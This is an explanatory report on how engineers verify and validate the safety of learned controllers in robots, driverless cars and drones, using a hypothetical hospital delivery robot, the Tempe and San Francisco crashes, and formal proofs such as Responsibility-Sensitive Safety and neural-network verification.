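# Verification and validation evidence for the safety of AI agents in physical systems

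## What are verification and validation, and what counts as evidence of safety?

Verification and validation are checks that engineers do before they or a regulator accept a system for use. Verification is checking that the system meets its stated requirements. Validation is checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, are right for real use. Engineers applied both to aircraft, railways and office software long before any of these contained machine learning. They now apply them to driverless cars, drones and delivery robots to support the claim that these machines are safe enough to work around people.

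An AI agent in a physical system is a machine in which learned software chooses the actions, without a person approving each one. Learned software gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include a driverless taxi that decides when to pull out at a junction, a drone that picks its own route around a bridge it is inspecting, and a warehouse robot that works out how to pass a worker in an aisle. A drone that a pilot steers from the ground is not an AI agent in this sense. Hospitals use delivery robots to carry specimens to laboratories and move empty beds between floors, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026). Such a robot counts as an AI agent if learned software steers it, but one that follows a strip on the floor and stops when its bumper touches something is ordinary automation.

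*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that people can usually undo a mistake in software, but a robot's mistake is often irreversible. If a booking system loses a record, its operator can restore it from a backup. If a robot knocks over a patient who then breaks a hip, the maker may correct the program the same day, and every other robot in the fleet may be safer for it, but the hip is still broken. This is a reason to gather evidence of safety before robots start work, but it also limits how anyone can gather it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, observes that systematically testing the situations in which a robot may harm people would be neither ethical nor legal. Nobody may therefore deliberately collect the most direct evidence about injuries.

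### A delivery robot and its pilot

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital wants robots to carry medicines and samples between its pharmacy, wards and laboratory. Each robot is a wheeled cabinet that shares corridors and lifts with patients, visitors and staff. Machine-learning software recognises people in camera images and chooses the robot's speed and path. In a pilot, 10 robots work 8 hours a day for 60 days without an injury. The maker now plans a fleet of 500 robots in many hospitals, each working 4,000 hours a year, and must give reasons to believe the fleet will be safe.

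### Requirements, and two ways of checking

A requirement is a stated condition that the system must meet. Some requirements are too vague to check. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, advised developers to make sure early on that every requirement is testable. His example of an untestable requirement is "real-time response to status queries", which he replaces with a time limit for each type of query, from 2 seconds to 2 minutes. For a robot, "Keep a safe distance from patients" is also too vague. "While moving, stay at least 50 centimetres from every person" is testable, because an observer with a tape measure can check whether the robot complied. That check doesn't show whether 50 centimetres is the right distance.

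The standard definitions of verification and validation differ in which requirements the evidence must concern. In Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), *verification* (2024) is defined as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Electropedia's *validation* (2024) is nearly identical, except that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". Both entries follow the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary of quality management. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026.

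Most engineers remember the distinction as two questions from Barry Boehm. UC Irvine's course slides, *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), give them as "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. The slides include a sample requirement that illustrates the difference, perhaps unintentionally. A train's doors shall open when the train is stopped, and the criterion for success is that they open once ground speed is zero. A controller that opens the doors of a train halted in a tunnel passes verification because it meets this requirement. To find the error, someone must validate the requirement by comparing it with the places where trains actually stop.

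It helps to ask both questions about the requirements as well as the finished product, as Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) did in a presentation to systems engineers. For the delivery robot, this gives four checks: whether the requirements are correct and complete as written, whether they represent the need, whether there is objective evidence that the robot satisfies them, and whether the robot satisfies the need with representative staff on a representative ward. Their presentation refers to the customer's need, and NASA's *Product Validation* likewise describes validation as done for customers and users. That is too narrow for safety, because the robot could also hurt people who neither bought it nor use it, such as a visitor in a corridor.

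Not every field uses the words this way. The UC Irvine slides, following Boehm's 1984 paper, formally define validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements, which is closer to what the IEC vocabulary calls verification. In a note, IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, similarly describes validation as demonstrating that the system meets its safety requirements specification. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* objects that this usage leaves engineers without a word for software that meets its specification but acts wrongly in circumstances the specification never covered. In machine learning, a validation set is data that developers hold back from training to compare versions of a model. A robot's person detector can do very well on such a set even if nobody has yet asked what the robot should do after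 detecting a person. A maker's statement that a system has passed validation therefore means little unless the maker also says what it checked the system against.

### From a hazard to a safety claim

Evidence about a machine like this forms a chain. In Roboticlab's *V&V of Software Systems and Middleware*, a guide to checking the software of autonomous systems, the chain starts with hazards and operational assumptions, continues through requirements, design reviews and tests, and ends with release and monitoring. The following example traces one hazard through the chain, using invented numbers.

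The hazard is that a patient steps out of a doorway and the robot hits them. Because of this hazard, the team set the requirement above, that a moving robot stays at least 50 centimetres from every person. The step from hazard to requirement must be validated by checking whether the team thought of the right hazards and whether 50 centimetres would protect a patient who is unsteady on a walking frame.

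Next comes a design. The robot travels at up to 1 metre per second, it takes 0.3 seconds to recognise a person and apply the brakes, and the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is the speed times the reaction time, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

1 × 0.3 + 1² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.8 metres

If the robot first sees a patient 1.5 metres ahead, and the patient stands still, it stops 70 centimetres short. The design meets the requirement, and this calculation already counts as verification, although no robot has been built yet. The claim also depends on assumptions, which are conditions that the calculation does not establish. On a freshly mopped floor, the brakes might provide only half the deceleration. The stopping distance would then grow to 1.3 metres, leaving a gap of 20 centimetres, and the robot would violate its requirement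 even though every component worked as designed.

Then the team builds the robot and measures it. Tests of single parts, such as the detector or the brakes, are verification, and so are tests of the parts together. Testing the parts together matters because timing faults often appear only when everything runs at once. The 0.3 seconds may hold on an idle computer but not on a busy one. Roboticlab warns that such integration tests often take place in clean laboratory conditions, without peak load or degraded sensors. When the whole robot drives through a ward, the same run can serve as both verification and validation. Measuring the gap to each passer-by is verification, while noticing that patients press themselves against the wall as the robot approaches is validation, because it is evidence about whether the requirement itself is right.

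Before release, the team confirms that the delivered robots run the software it tested. The team needs this confirmation before it can justify the safety claim that the robots are safe enough to work in these corridors. After release, monitoring checks whether the assumptions still hold.

Errors are common near the start of this chain, and they carry through to every later link. In data from the contractor TRW and from IBM, Boehm found that requirements and design errors outnumbered coding errors on large projects, and that errors cost more to correct the later they were found. Those projects are more than forty years old and their code was written by hand, so the proportions may not carry over to learned software. But someone still has to think of a condition like the mopped floor before anyone can write a requirement about it.

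### Kinds of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It links each part of the safety claim to the evidence and assumptions it depends on.

Regulators have begun to ask for a safety case. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles and built them around one, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must show that their vehicles are at least as safe as a competent human driver. Their evidence must come from simulation, proving grounds and real-world trials, and they must keep monitoring the vehicles in service. The possible evidence for a delivery robot is much the same.

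| Kind of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Analysis | Whether a design could meet a requirement, by calculation, before anyone builds it |
| Proof | That a mathematical model of the system meets a requirement in every case the model covers |
| Test | What the real robot, or a part of it, does under chosen and controlled conditions |
| Simulation | How the software behaves in very many situations, including ones too dangerous to stage, as far as the simulator resembles the hospital |
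| Pilot | How a few robots behave among real people at real sites for a limited time |
| Service record | How often failures have happened across the whole fleet, in the conditions it has met so far |

Other lists group the methods differently. NASA counts simulation as a form of analysis and adds inspection, which for the robot could mean checking that the emergency stop button is there and within reach. In *System-level verification*, part of its guidance on robots and autonomous systems, the University of York expects most evidence about a whole system to come from real or simulated testing, and names formal proof as the alternative.

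The kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Tests, pilots and service records sample what the real machine does, and the sample may miss the dangerous situation. The chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* quotes what the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said about programs in 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Proof covers every case in a model, but the model may leave out a hazard such as a wet floor. Simulation has both weaknesses because it samples cases from a model. However, it is the only item in the table that can test the robot with a thousand patients without putting any of them at risk.

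None of the six belongs wholly to verification or wholly to validation. The distinction depends on whether the engineer compares the result with the written requirement (verification) or with the need behind it (validation). It does not depend on the setting, since the Electropedia entry allows the conditions of use in validation to be "real or simulated".

### Where, how often, and out of how much

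A pilot deployment or service record yields a count of failures, which means nothing unless whoever reports it also says where the machine worked, how they defined a failure and how much work the machine did.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to operate, such as places, weather and speeds. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft UN rules emphasise defining the ODD. For the delivery robot, the ODD might be mapped corridors and lifts, dry and level floors, and speeds up to 1 metre per second. The operational profile is how often each condition or situation occurs in real use. Two places within the same ODD can have very different profiles. The robot may meet a walking frame every few minutes on a ward for elderly patients, but only once a month in a laboratory wing.

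A failure is the unwanted event being counted, such as an injury, a collision or a near miss. Each choice gives a different total for the same weeks of work. The delivery robot's pilot counts only injuries, so if the robot brushed a visitor's coat on day 12, that would not count as a failure.

Exposure is the amount of operation in which failures could have occurred, measured in units such as hours, miles or trips. The choice of unit can change how sites compare. Six delivery robots began a pilot in two Moscow hospitals in March 2026, and Moskva News Agency's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026) gives the city's figures for the first three months. The robots made 2,685 deliveries and drove 1,682 kilometres at one hospital, and made 1,905 deliveries and drove 360 kilometres at the other. The first hospital had 1.4 times the exposure of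 the second by deliveries, but 4.7 times by distance. The better unit depends on how the harm occurs. The chance of running into someone in a corridor probably grows with distance, while the chance of trapping a nurse's fingers in a robot's drawer grows with the number of deliveries.

We measure the invented pilot in hours because its plan was stated in hours. Ten robots worked 8 hours a day for 60 days, a total of 4,800 robot-hours, with no injuries. Statistical analysis is needed to estimate how high the injury rate could still be given that record. The planned fleet would work 2 million robot-hours a year, or nearly 5,500 on an average day, which is more than the pilot's total over two months.

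## How can a system meet its requirements and still be unsafe?

Verification takes the requirements as given, and the hospital robot's 50-centimetre rule could be wrong in several ways.

The simplest error is to leave out a situation. The rule covers only a moving robot, so a robot that parks across a ward door during a fire complies with it. A threshold can also be wrong. For example, 50 centimetres may be too little for a patient on a walking frame. Or the requirement may concern a proxy, something that is easier to measure than the harm and usually goes along with it. Here, distance is the proxy for injury. A robot that rolls up silently behind a patient and stops 60 centimetres away meets the requirement, but the patient could still turn, startle, fall and break a hip.

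Two rules can conflict. Suppose the robot must also keep corridors clear for emergency teams. When it meets a resuscitation team in a narrow corridor, it must either pass within 50 centimetres of someone or stay put and block them. Unless the designers have decided which rule takes priority, the outcome depends on how the code happens to be written. Finally, people may not behave as the designers expected, as Boeing found with the pilots of its 737 MAX. Patients may lean on the robot, and nurses may hang bags over its camera.

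A careful reader can sometimes find a conflict between the two rules by comparing them, but finding the other errors requires checking the requirement against conditions in the hospital.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while an employee supervised from the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

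The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead and the car was doing 44 mph (71 km/h). The software then classified her as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
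| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its class and its earlier positions. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would probably continue along it. But the software discarded the earlier positions whenever the class changed, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that had not yet moved. Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and pedestrians away from a crossing were assigned no goal. The software could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman as one. The NTSB gives slightly inconsistent reasons for this, as one passage attributes it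 to the absence of a crossing, while another says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to jaywalk.

The braking rules made things worse. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second because Uber worried about false alarms and expected the operator to take over. If the car still could not avoid the crash within those limits, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact. This sequence began 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

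The car could have stopped in time with its existing brakes. Within Uber's limits, it would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to its full permitted braking. From 44 mph, it would have covered about 25 metres in that time and another 16 metres before stopping, 41 metres in all. It was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, when the software classified the woman as a vehicle travelling along the next lane.

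Verification could have caught part of this. A tester pushing a bicycle across a closed track could have shown the software repeatedly changing its classification, which would have counted as a failure if Uber had required the software to keep track of anything crossing the car's path. But a test of the braking logic against its design would have passed, because the software waited a second and then began to slow the car gently, as designed. Validation was needed to show that this design was wrong for a road where people cross between junctions.

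Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers, although the company knew its test cars would meet them. The cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators encountered jaywalkers on the road ("routinely" in one passage of NTSB's report, "occasionally" in another), and trainers used motorised dummies to prepare them for these encounters.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history, allow for jaywalkers and brake without the one-second wait. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The wait had been there because of false alarms, and Uber reported no increase in them with the new version. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, so this is weak evidence that the software could brake for real hazards at the old speed without more false alarms.

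### The San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who had stopped in its lane while crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres.

The engineering consultancy Exponent worked out why in a partly redacted analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The software chose its response to a collision partly by where the vehicle had been hit, which it inferred from the tracks of nearby objects just before the impact. By then the woman was so low and close that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. Its rule for a side impact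 was to pull over in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot, and the taxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second.

The software had also stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the second movement because, after a collision, the software treated any unidentified object as a pedestrian. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

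Verification could have caught more here than in Tempe. Testing with a dummy lying in front of the bumper would have exposed the error about the side impact, and comparing the map with the street would have exposed the mislabelled edge. Engineers could also have checked the taxi against California traffic law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian on a crossing to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, before the Nissan hit her, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

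Even if the impact really had been on the side, the requirement itself might have been wrong. Only validation can establish whether a taxi that has just hit someone should pull over by itself. The industry calls the stable stop at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that nothing guarantees the risk is minimal. Stopping out of traffic is a proxy for safety, and it fails when somebody is under the car. Koopman would have made the taxi wait for Cruise's remote staff, who connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened. He can imagine that the designers chose otherwise because Cruise had been heavily criticised for stranded taxis that blocked traffic. If so, two requirements were in conflict, and the designers gave too much weight to clearing the road.

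A long driving record would probably not have revealed the problem. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven just over 5 million miles before they first injured a pedestrian. At that rate, the expected number of such collisions over that distance is between 0.05 and 0.5, so most likely there would have been none.

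### Harm without a fault

The car industry's standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), usually called SOTIF after its subtitle, "Safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise because the specification is inadequate or because the sensors and software cannot perform well enough, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 includes misuse that designers could reasonably foresee, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. Its introduction gives examples such as a system that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, and adds that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025. It applies only to road vehicles, but its reasoning suits a hospital robot just as well.

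An inadequacy of this kind may do no harm for years, until the machine encounters a particular circumstance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) follows the standard in calling this a triggering condition. In Tempe it was a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and in San Francisco a person low on the ground in front of the bumper. For the robot it could be a wet floor.

ISO 21448 sorts situations into four areas by whether the engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the delivery robot, the areas might contain situations like these.

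| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A nurse walks towards the robot in a dry corridor | The floor is wet, and the team knows that the brakes are weaker there |
| Unknown | A balloon drifts past, which nobody planned for, and the robot carries on safely | Low sun on a polished floor hides a seated patient from the camera, and nobody has thought of it |

Whether a situation is known depends on whose knowledge counts. Uber's operators and trainers knew about jaywalkers, so the Tempe crash came from a known hazard that the company had not dealt with. The designers of the Cruise taxi probably did not know about the sequence of events that occurred in San Francisco. Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked the woman.

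Engineers shrink the known hazardous area by changing the design, restricting where the machine may work or handing control to a person, and then verifying the result. The hospital might fit better brakes or keep the robot off wet floors. Engineers shrink the unknown hazardous area by searching for hazardous situations through varied tests and trial operation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake with a learned pedestrian detector, explains that once the team discovers a hazardous situation, it becomes known and the team must deal with it. The known hazardous area may therefore grow before it shrinks. The work stops when the remaining risk meets criteria that the team set beforehand. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard also requires monitoring in service, which can include checking whether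 the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

A list of passed tests cannot show how large the unknown hazardous area is, because it covers only scenarios its writers already knew about. A longer list may not help. A team can turn one wet-floor test into fifty by varying the robot's speed and the patient's position, and learn nothing about how low sun affects the robot. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, found that the standard has no method or metric for the size of the hazardous set, though it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Size would be a poor measure of risk anyway. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the areas represent numbers of scenarios, while risk also depends on how often each one occurs and how severe the harm is.

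What a team can estimate is how often real use still turns up something new. Suppose it logs 1,000 ordinary deliveries, sorts the hazardous moments into kinds, and finds 5 kinds that occurred exactly once. A standard estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, divides the second number by the first:

5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005

About one delivery in 200 should then involve a kind of hazard that the team has not yet seen. This estimate holds only if the deliveries are a representative sample of real use, and hand-picked tests are not. It also doesn't predict whether the next new hazard will cause a bruised shin or a death.

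### Finding out whether requirements are right

Hazard analysis can begin before the robot is built. ISO 21448 suggests systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as one method, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) tries it out on an autonomous vehicle. Analysts list the commands that a controller can give and ask when each would be dangerous, for instance if it came too late or at the wrong moment. For the command "pull over after a collision", one fairly obvious answer is "when someone is under the vehicle", which analysts can reach without imagining the Nissan. For the hospital robot, the analysts should include nurses, porters and patients, because an engineer may not know that unsteady patients grab anything at waist height. But a group can list only what its members know or can imagine, and it may dismiss whatever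 sounds far-fetched. Koopman warns developers not to let their own sense of what is realistic override methodical analysis.

Field observation corrects wrong assumptions about everyday conditions. For example, an observer could spend a week on hospital wards counting walking frames and wet floors. But a week is too short to catch rare events, and an observer can't learn how people will treat a robot from a ward that doesn't have one. Observations also help only if someone acts on them. Operators of Uber's self-driving cars had seen jaywalkers, but the software's design did not change.

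Trials with patients, visitors and staff show how people treat the robot. But for ethical reasons they may leave out the frailest patients, for whom 50 centimetres matters most. Trials also tend to be too short for habits to form. The operator in Tempe had completed a three-week training programme, earned a performance award and driven the route 73 times. The NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation, and cited research showing that the less often a system fails, the less well people monitor it. A short trial with a newly trained operator could easily have suggested that human supervision worked. Continued observation was more informative. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber's cabin videos showed 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

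Outside reviewers may not share the designers' assumptions, but their findings depend on what the client shows them and asks them to examine. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators after the crash. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The safety of the vehicles was outside the firm's remit. Exponent examined the technology but did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. Public agencies are more independent, but they often investigate after the harm has occurred. After receiving two reports of crashes involving pedestrians, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated whether Cruise's vehicles drove cautiously enough around them.

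### Requirements hidden in training data

Some engineers may object that verification and validation blur together for learned systems. To build a machine-learning detector of people, developers collect thousands of pictures, mark the people in them and train the software until its output agrees with the marks. Nobody writes down what a person looks like, so the pictures serve as most of the requirement as well as the material used to build the detector. On this view, checking whether the detector is right means checking the data.

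A detector that misses a patient lying on the floor has failed if its requirement was to "detect every person", but if the team defined a person only by a set of pictures of people standing up, the requirement was incomplete and the detector may have met it perfectly.

Still, the two checks need different evidence. Testing the detector on pictures the team held back shows whether it agrees with the team's marks. Someone has to visit the ward to find out whether those pictures resemble it. The team can also write down much of what the data leave implicit, such as that the pictures must include people on the floor, in wheelchairs and half hidden by curtains. An engineer can then verify the data against that list, and a nurse can help validate the list. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* similarly separates the two activities, using verification for the known hazardous scenarios and validation to look for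 unknown ones. No list will be complete, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that SOTIF explicitly allows for unknown situations that the training data do not cover.

The requirements for the whole machine do not come from the training data. Cruise used a learned model to predict where the pedestrian would go, but an engineer can check the taxi's speed against California law without understanding that model. Several of the decisions that mattered most in the two crashes were design rules, such as discarding an object's history or pulling over after a side impact. The objection is stronger for a robot that a single learned model controls from camera to wheels, because it has fewer such rules to inspect. The hospital can still specify how close that robot may come to a patient, and ask patients whether that distance is far enough.

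## What does verification establish when the controller is learned?

Suppose the hospital has settled on 50 centimetres, and the robot's maker must show that the robot keeps to it. If the software were hand-written, part of the evidence would come from a reviewer reading the code line by line, linking each requirement to the lines that implement it and each line to a requirement. The programmer would have to justify or delete any line that has no matching requirement.

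A reviewer can learn little from reading the code of a neural network, the usual form of learned software. The code repeats a few operations, mostly multiplication and addition, and the robot's behaviour depends on the weights, which are numbers set during training. Confirming that the code multiplies correctly does not show whether the robot will stop for a patient. No one can trace the 50-centimetre rule to particular weights either, because most weights affect nearly everything the network does.

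Verifiers can still derive tests from the requirements. They can test "Detect every person" with pictures of people standing, sitting in wheelchairs and lying on the floor, and the distance rule with a series of runs past a dummy. For AI in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also counts robustness tests, performance monitoring and controls on the training data as evidence.

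Testers of hand-written code can look up its branches, such as "if the floor is wet, slow down", and run at least one test through each. In a common type of neural network, each unit is a branch because it passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of 300 such units, tiny by current standards, has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of branches. No test programme can try them all, and two scenes that look alike to a tester may lead to different combinations.

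A proof can cover every case at once if someone can state the cases mathematically. This is easiest for a simple rule that limits what any controller, learned or not, may do.

### Proving a safe following distance

In 2017 three researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The simplest case in Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, is a single lane where nobody reverses. The rear car must keep a gap large enough that it never hits the car in front. That gap depends on two speeds and four assumed values:

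- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_own is the braking that the rear car can always achieve.
- b_front is the hardest the front car will brake.

In the worst case these values allow, the front car brakes at b_front and travels v_f² ÷ (2·b_front) before it stops. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, covering v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaching a speed of v_r + ρ·a. It then brakes at only b_own and travels another (v_r + ρ·a)² ÷ (2·b_own) before it stops.

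Comparing the two stopping points would not be enough if the cars could touch on the way. They cannot, as long as the rear car has the weaker brakes. If the two cars ever reach the same speed, the rear car is the faster one from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. So the cars stay apart if the initial gap exceeds the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

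d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² ÷ (2·b_own) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_front)

If the result is negative, d is zero. With v_f and a set to zero, this is the calculation that gave the delivery robot a stopping distance of 0.8 metres. For two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_own = 4 and b_front = 8 metres per second squared, it gives:

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = about 40 metres

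The calculation above covers a single emergency. For a whole trip, RSS also specifies what the rear car must do whenever the gap falls below d. The car has its response time to react, and must then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Any trip therefore alternates between stretches where the gap is safe and stretches where it is unsafe. No collision can happen while the gap is safe, because the gap would have to become unsafe first. Each unsafe stretch begins with a gap of d, which the calculation covers. By induction, the car never hits the one in front, however long the trip. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, and carried the proof over to executable code.

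If a heavy load cuts b_own to 3, the third term grows to 73.5 metres and d to about 59. The theorem still holds, but it no longer covers a car that keeps a gap of only 40 metres. In the worst case, that car would hit the stopped car in front at 10.5 metres per second, or 38 km/h.

The condition about weaker brakes is easy to overlook because it appears in the proof and not in the formula. If b_own were 8 and b_front only 4, the formula would give zero for two cars at 20 metres per second, but the rear car would need nearly 2 metres because the gap would be smallest while both cars were still moving.

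### Who chooses the assumed values

A cautious engineer might assume that the front car can stop instantly, which raises d from 40 to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that traffic could not flow normally if every car assumed this, and they want regulators to set the values. IEEE (2022), in slides on its standard for such assumptions, quotes a German rule that sets one, letting an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. In the example, that makes d about 45 metres.

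The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published the standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of common traffic situations, it lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about what other road users might reasonably do. When one car follows another, the assumption is an upper limit on the leader's braking, b_front. Because these assumptions are about other road users, the standard would not have helped with b_own, the value that the heavy load changed. According to IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group behind the standard, it also does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

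A companion guide, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose the values, which can be hard. For pedestrians, the slides list a maximum of 1.8 metres per second for walkers in a laboratory, 4.6 for people at a junction, including jaywalkers, and 12.4 for runners, about Usain Bolt's top speed. A proof that assumes 1.8 does not cover a child running after a ball, but a car designed on the assumption that every pedestrian will run at 12.4 could hardly drive past a pavement.

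An amendment in May 2026 added more scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) lists eight companies as the group's voting members, including Waymo, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. So for now, industry largely decides what counts as reasonable.

### Proofs about the network itself

A learned controller may break a rule even if the rule is provably safe. Neural-network verification tries to prove that this can't happen. An engineer specifies an input region (a set of situations) and an output property (what the network must do in all of them), and a software tool searches for a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

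Take a toy network with two units that sets the delivery robot's speed from x, the distance in metres to the nearest person:

speed = ½·max(0, x) − ½·max(0, x − 1)

The input region is every x from 0 to 2, and the property is that the speed never exceeds 0.75 metres per second. The tool can't check infinitely many values of x one by one, so it computes bounds. Over this region, the first maximum lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the speed is at most ½·2 − ½·0 = 1. This bound is too high to prove the property, but it isn't a counterexample, because no single x makes the first maximum 2 and the second 0. The tool therefore splits the region into three pieces. The bound is 0.5 for x from 0 to 1, 0.75 from 1 to 1.5, and 0.75 from 1.5 to 2. These pieces cover the whole region, so the bounds prove the property. If the limit had been 0.4, the tool could have reported x = 1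 as a counterexample, since the speed there is 0.5.

The best current tools compute tighter bounds and choose better splits, but they work on the same principle. The number of pieces can grow very quickly as the network gets more units or inputs.

Much of the early work used ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had stored the advice in a huge table, and they compressed an early version of the table about a thousandfold into 45 networks of 300 units each. *Reluplex* (2017) verified properties of these networks, which were ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. A typical property was that the network advises a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

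Such a property concerns one decision, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters by working backwards from near misses. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight. They still usually found an encounter in which the networks failed in less than a minute. In one, the drone was already moving clear when the networks' advice turned it back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version that rounded its inputs. When the intruder could fly at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second, that proof held only for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second.

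Their search also found cases that random testing missed. In 150 million random simulated encounters between aircraft at changing relative altitudes, every near miss involved a drone flying at 343 feet per second or less, but the search found a near miss with a drone flying at 964 feet per second.

To cover whole journeys, verifiers can first prove that any controller that obeys a given rule is safe indefinitely, and then check that the network obeys the rule in every situation that can arise. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) developed this method. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied it to a network that drives a simulated car on a motorway by choosing whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. They proved the rule safe, but found counterexamples in which the network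 broke it, including 538 that ended in a crash in the simulator's default traffic.

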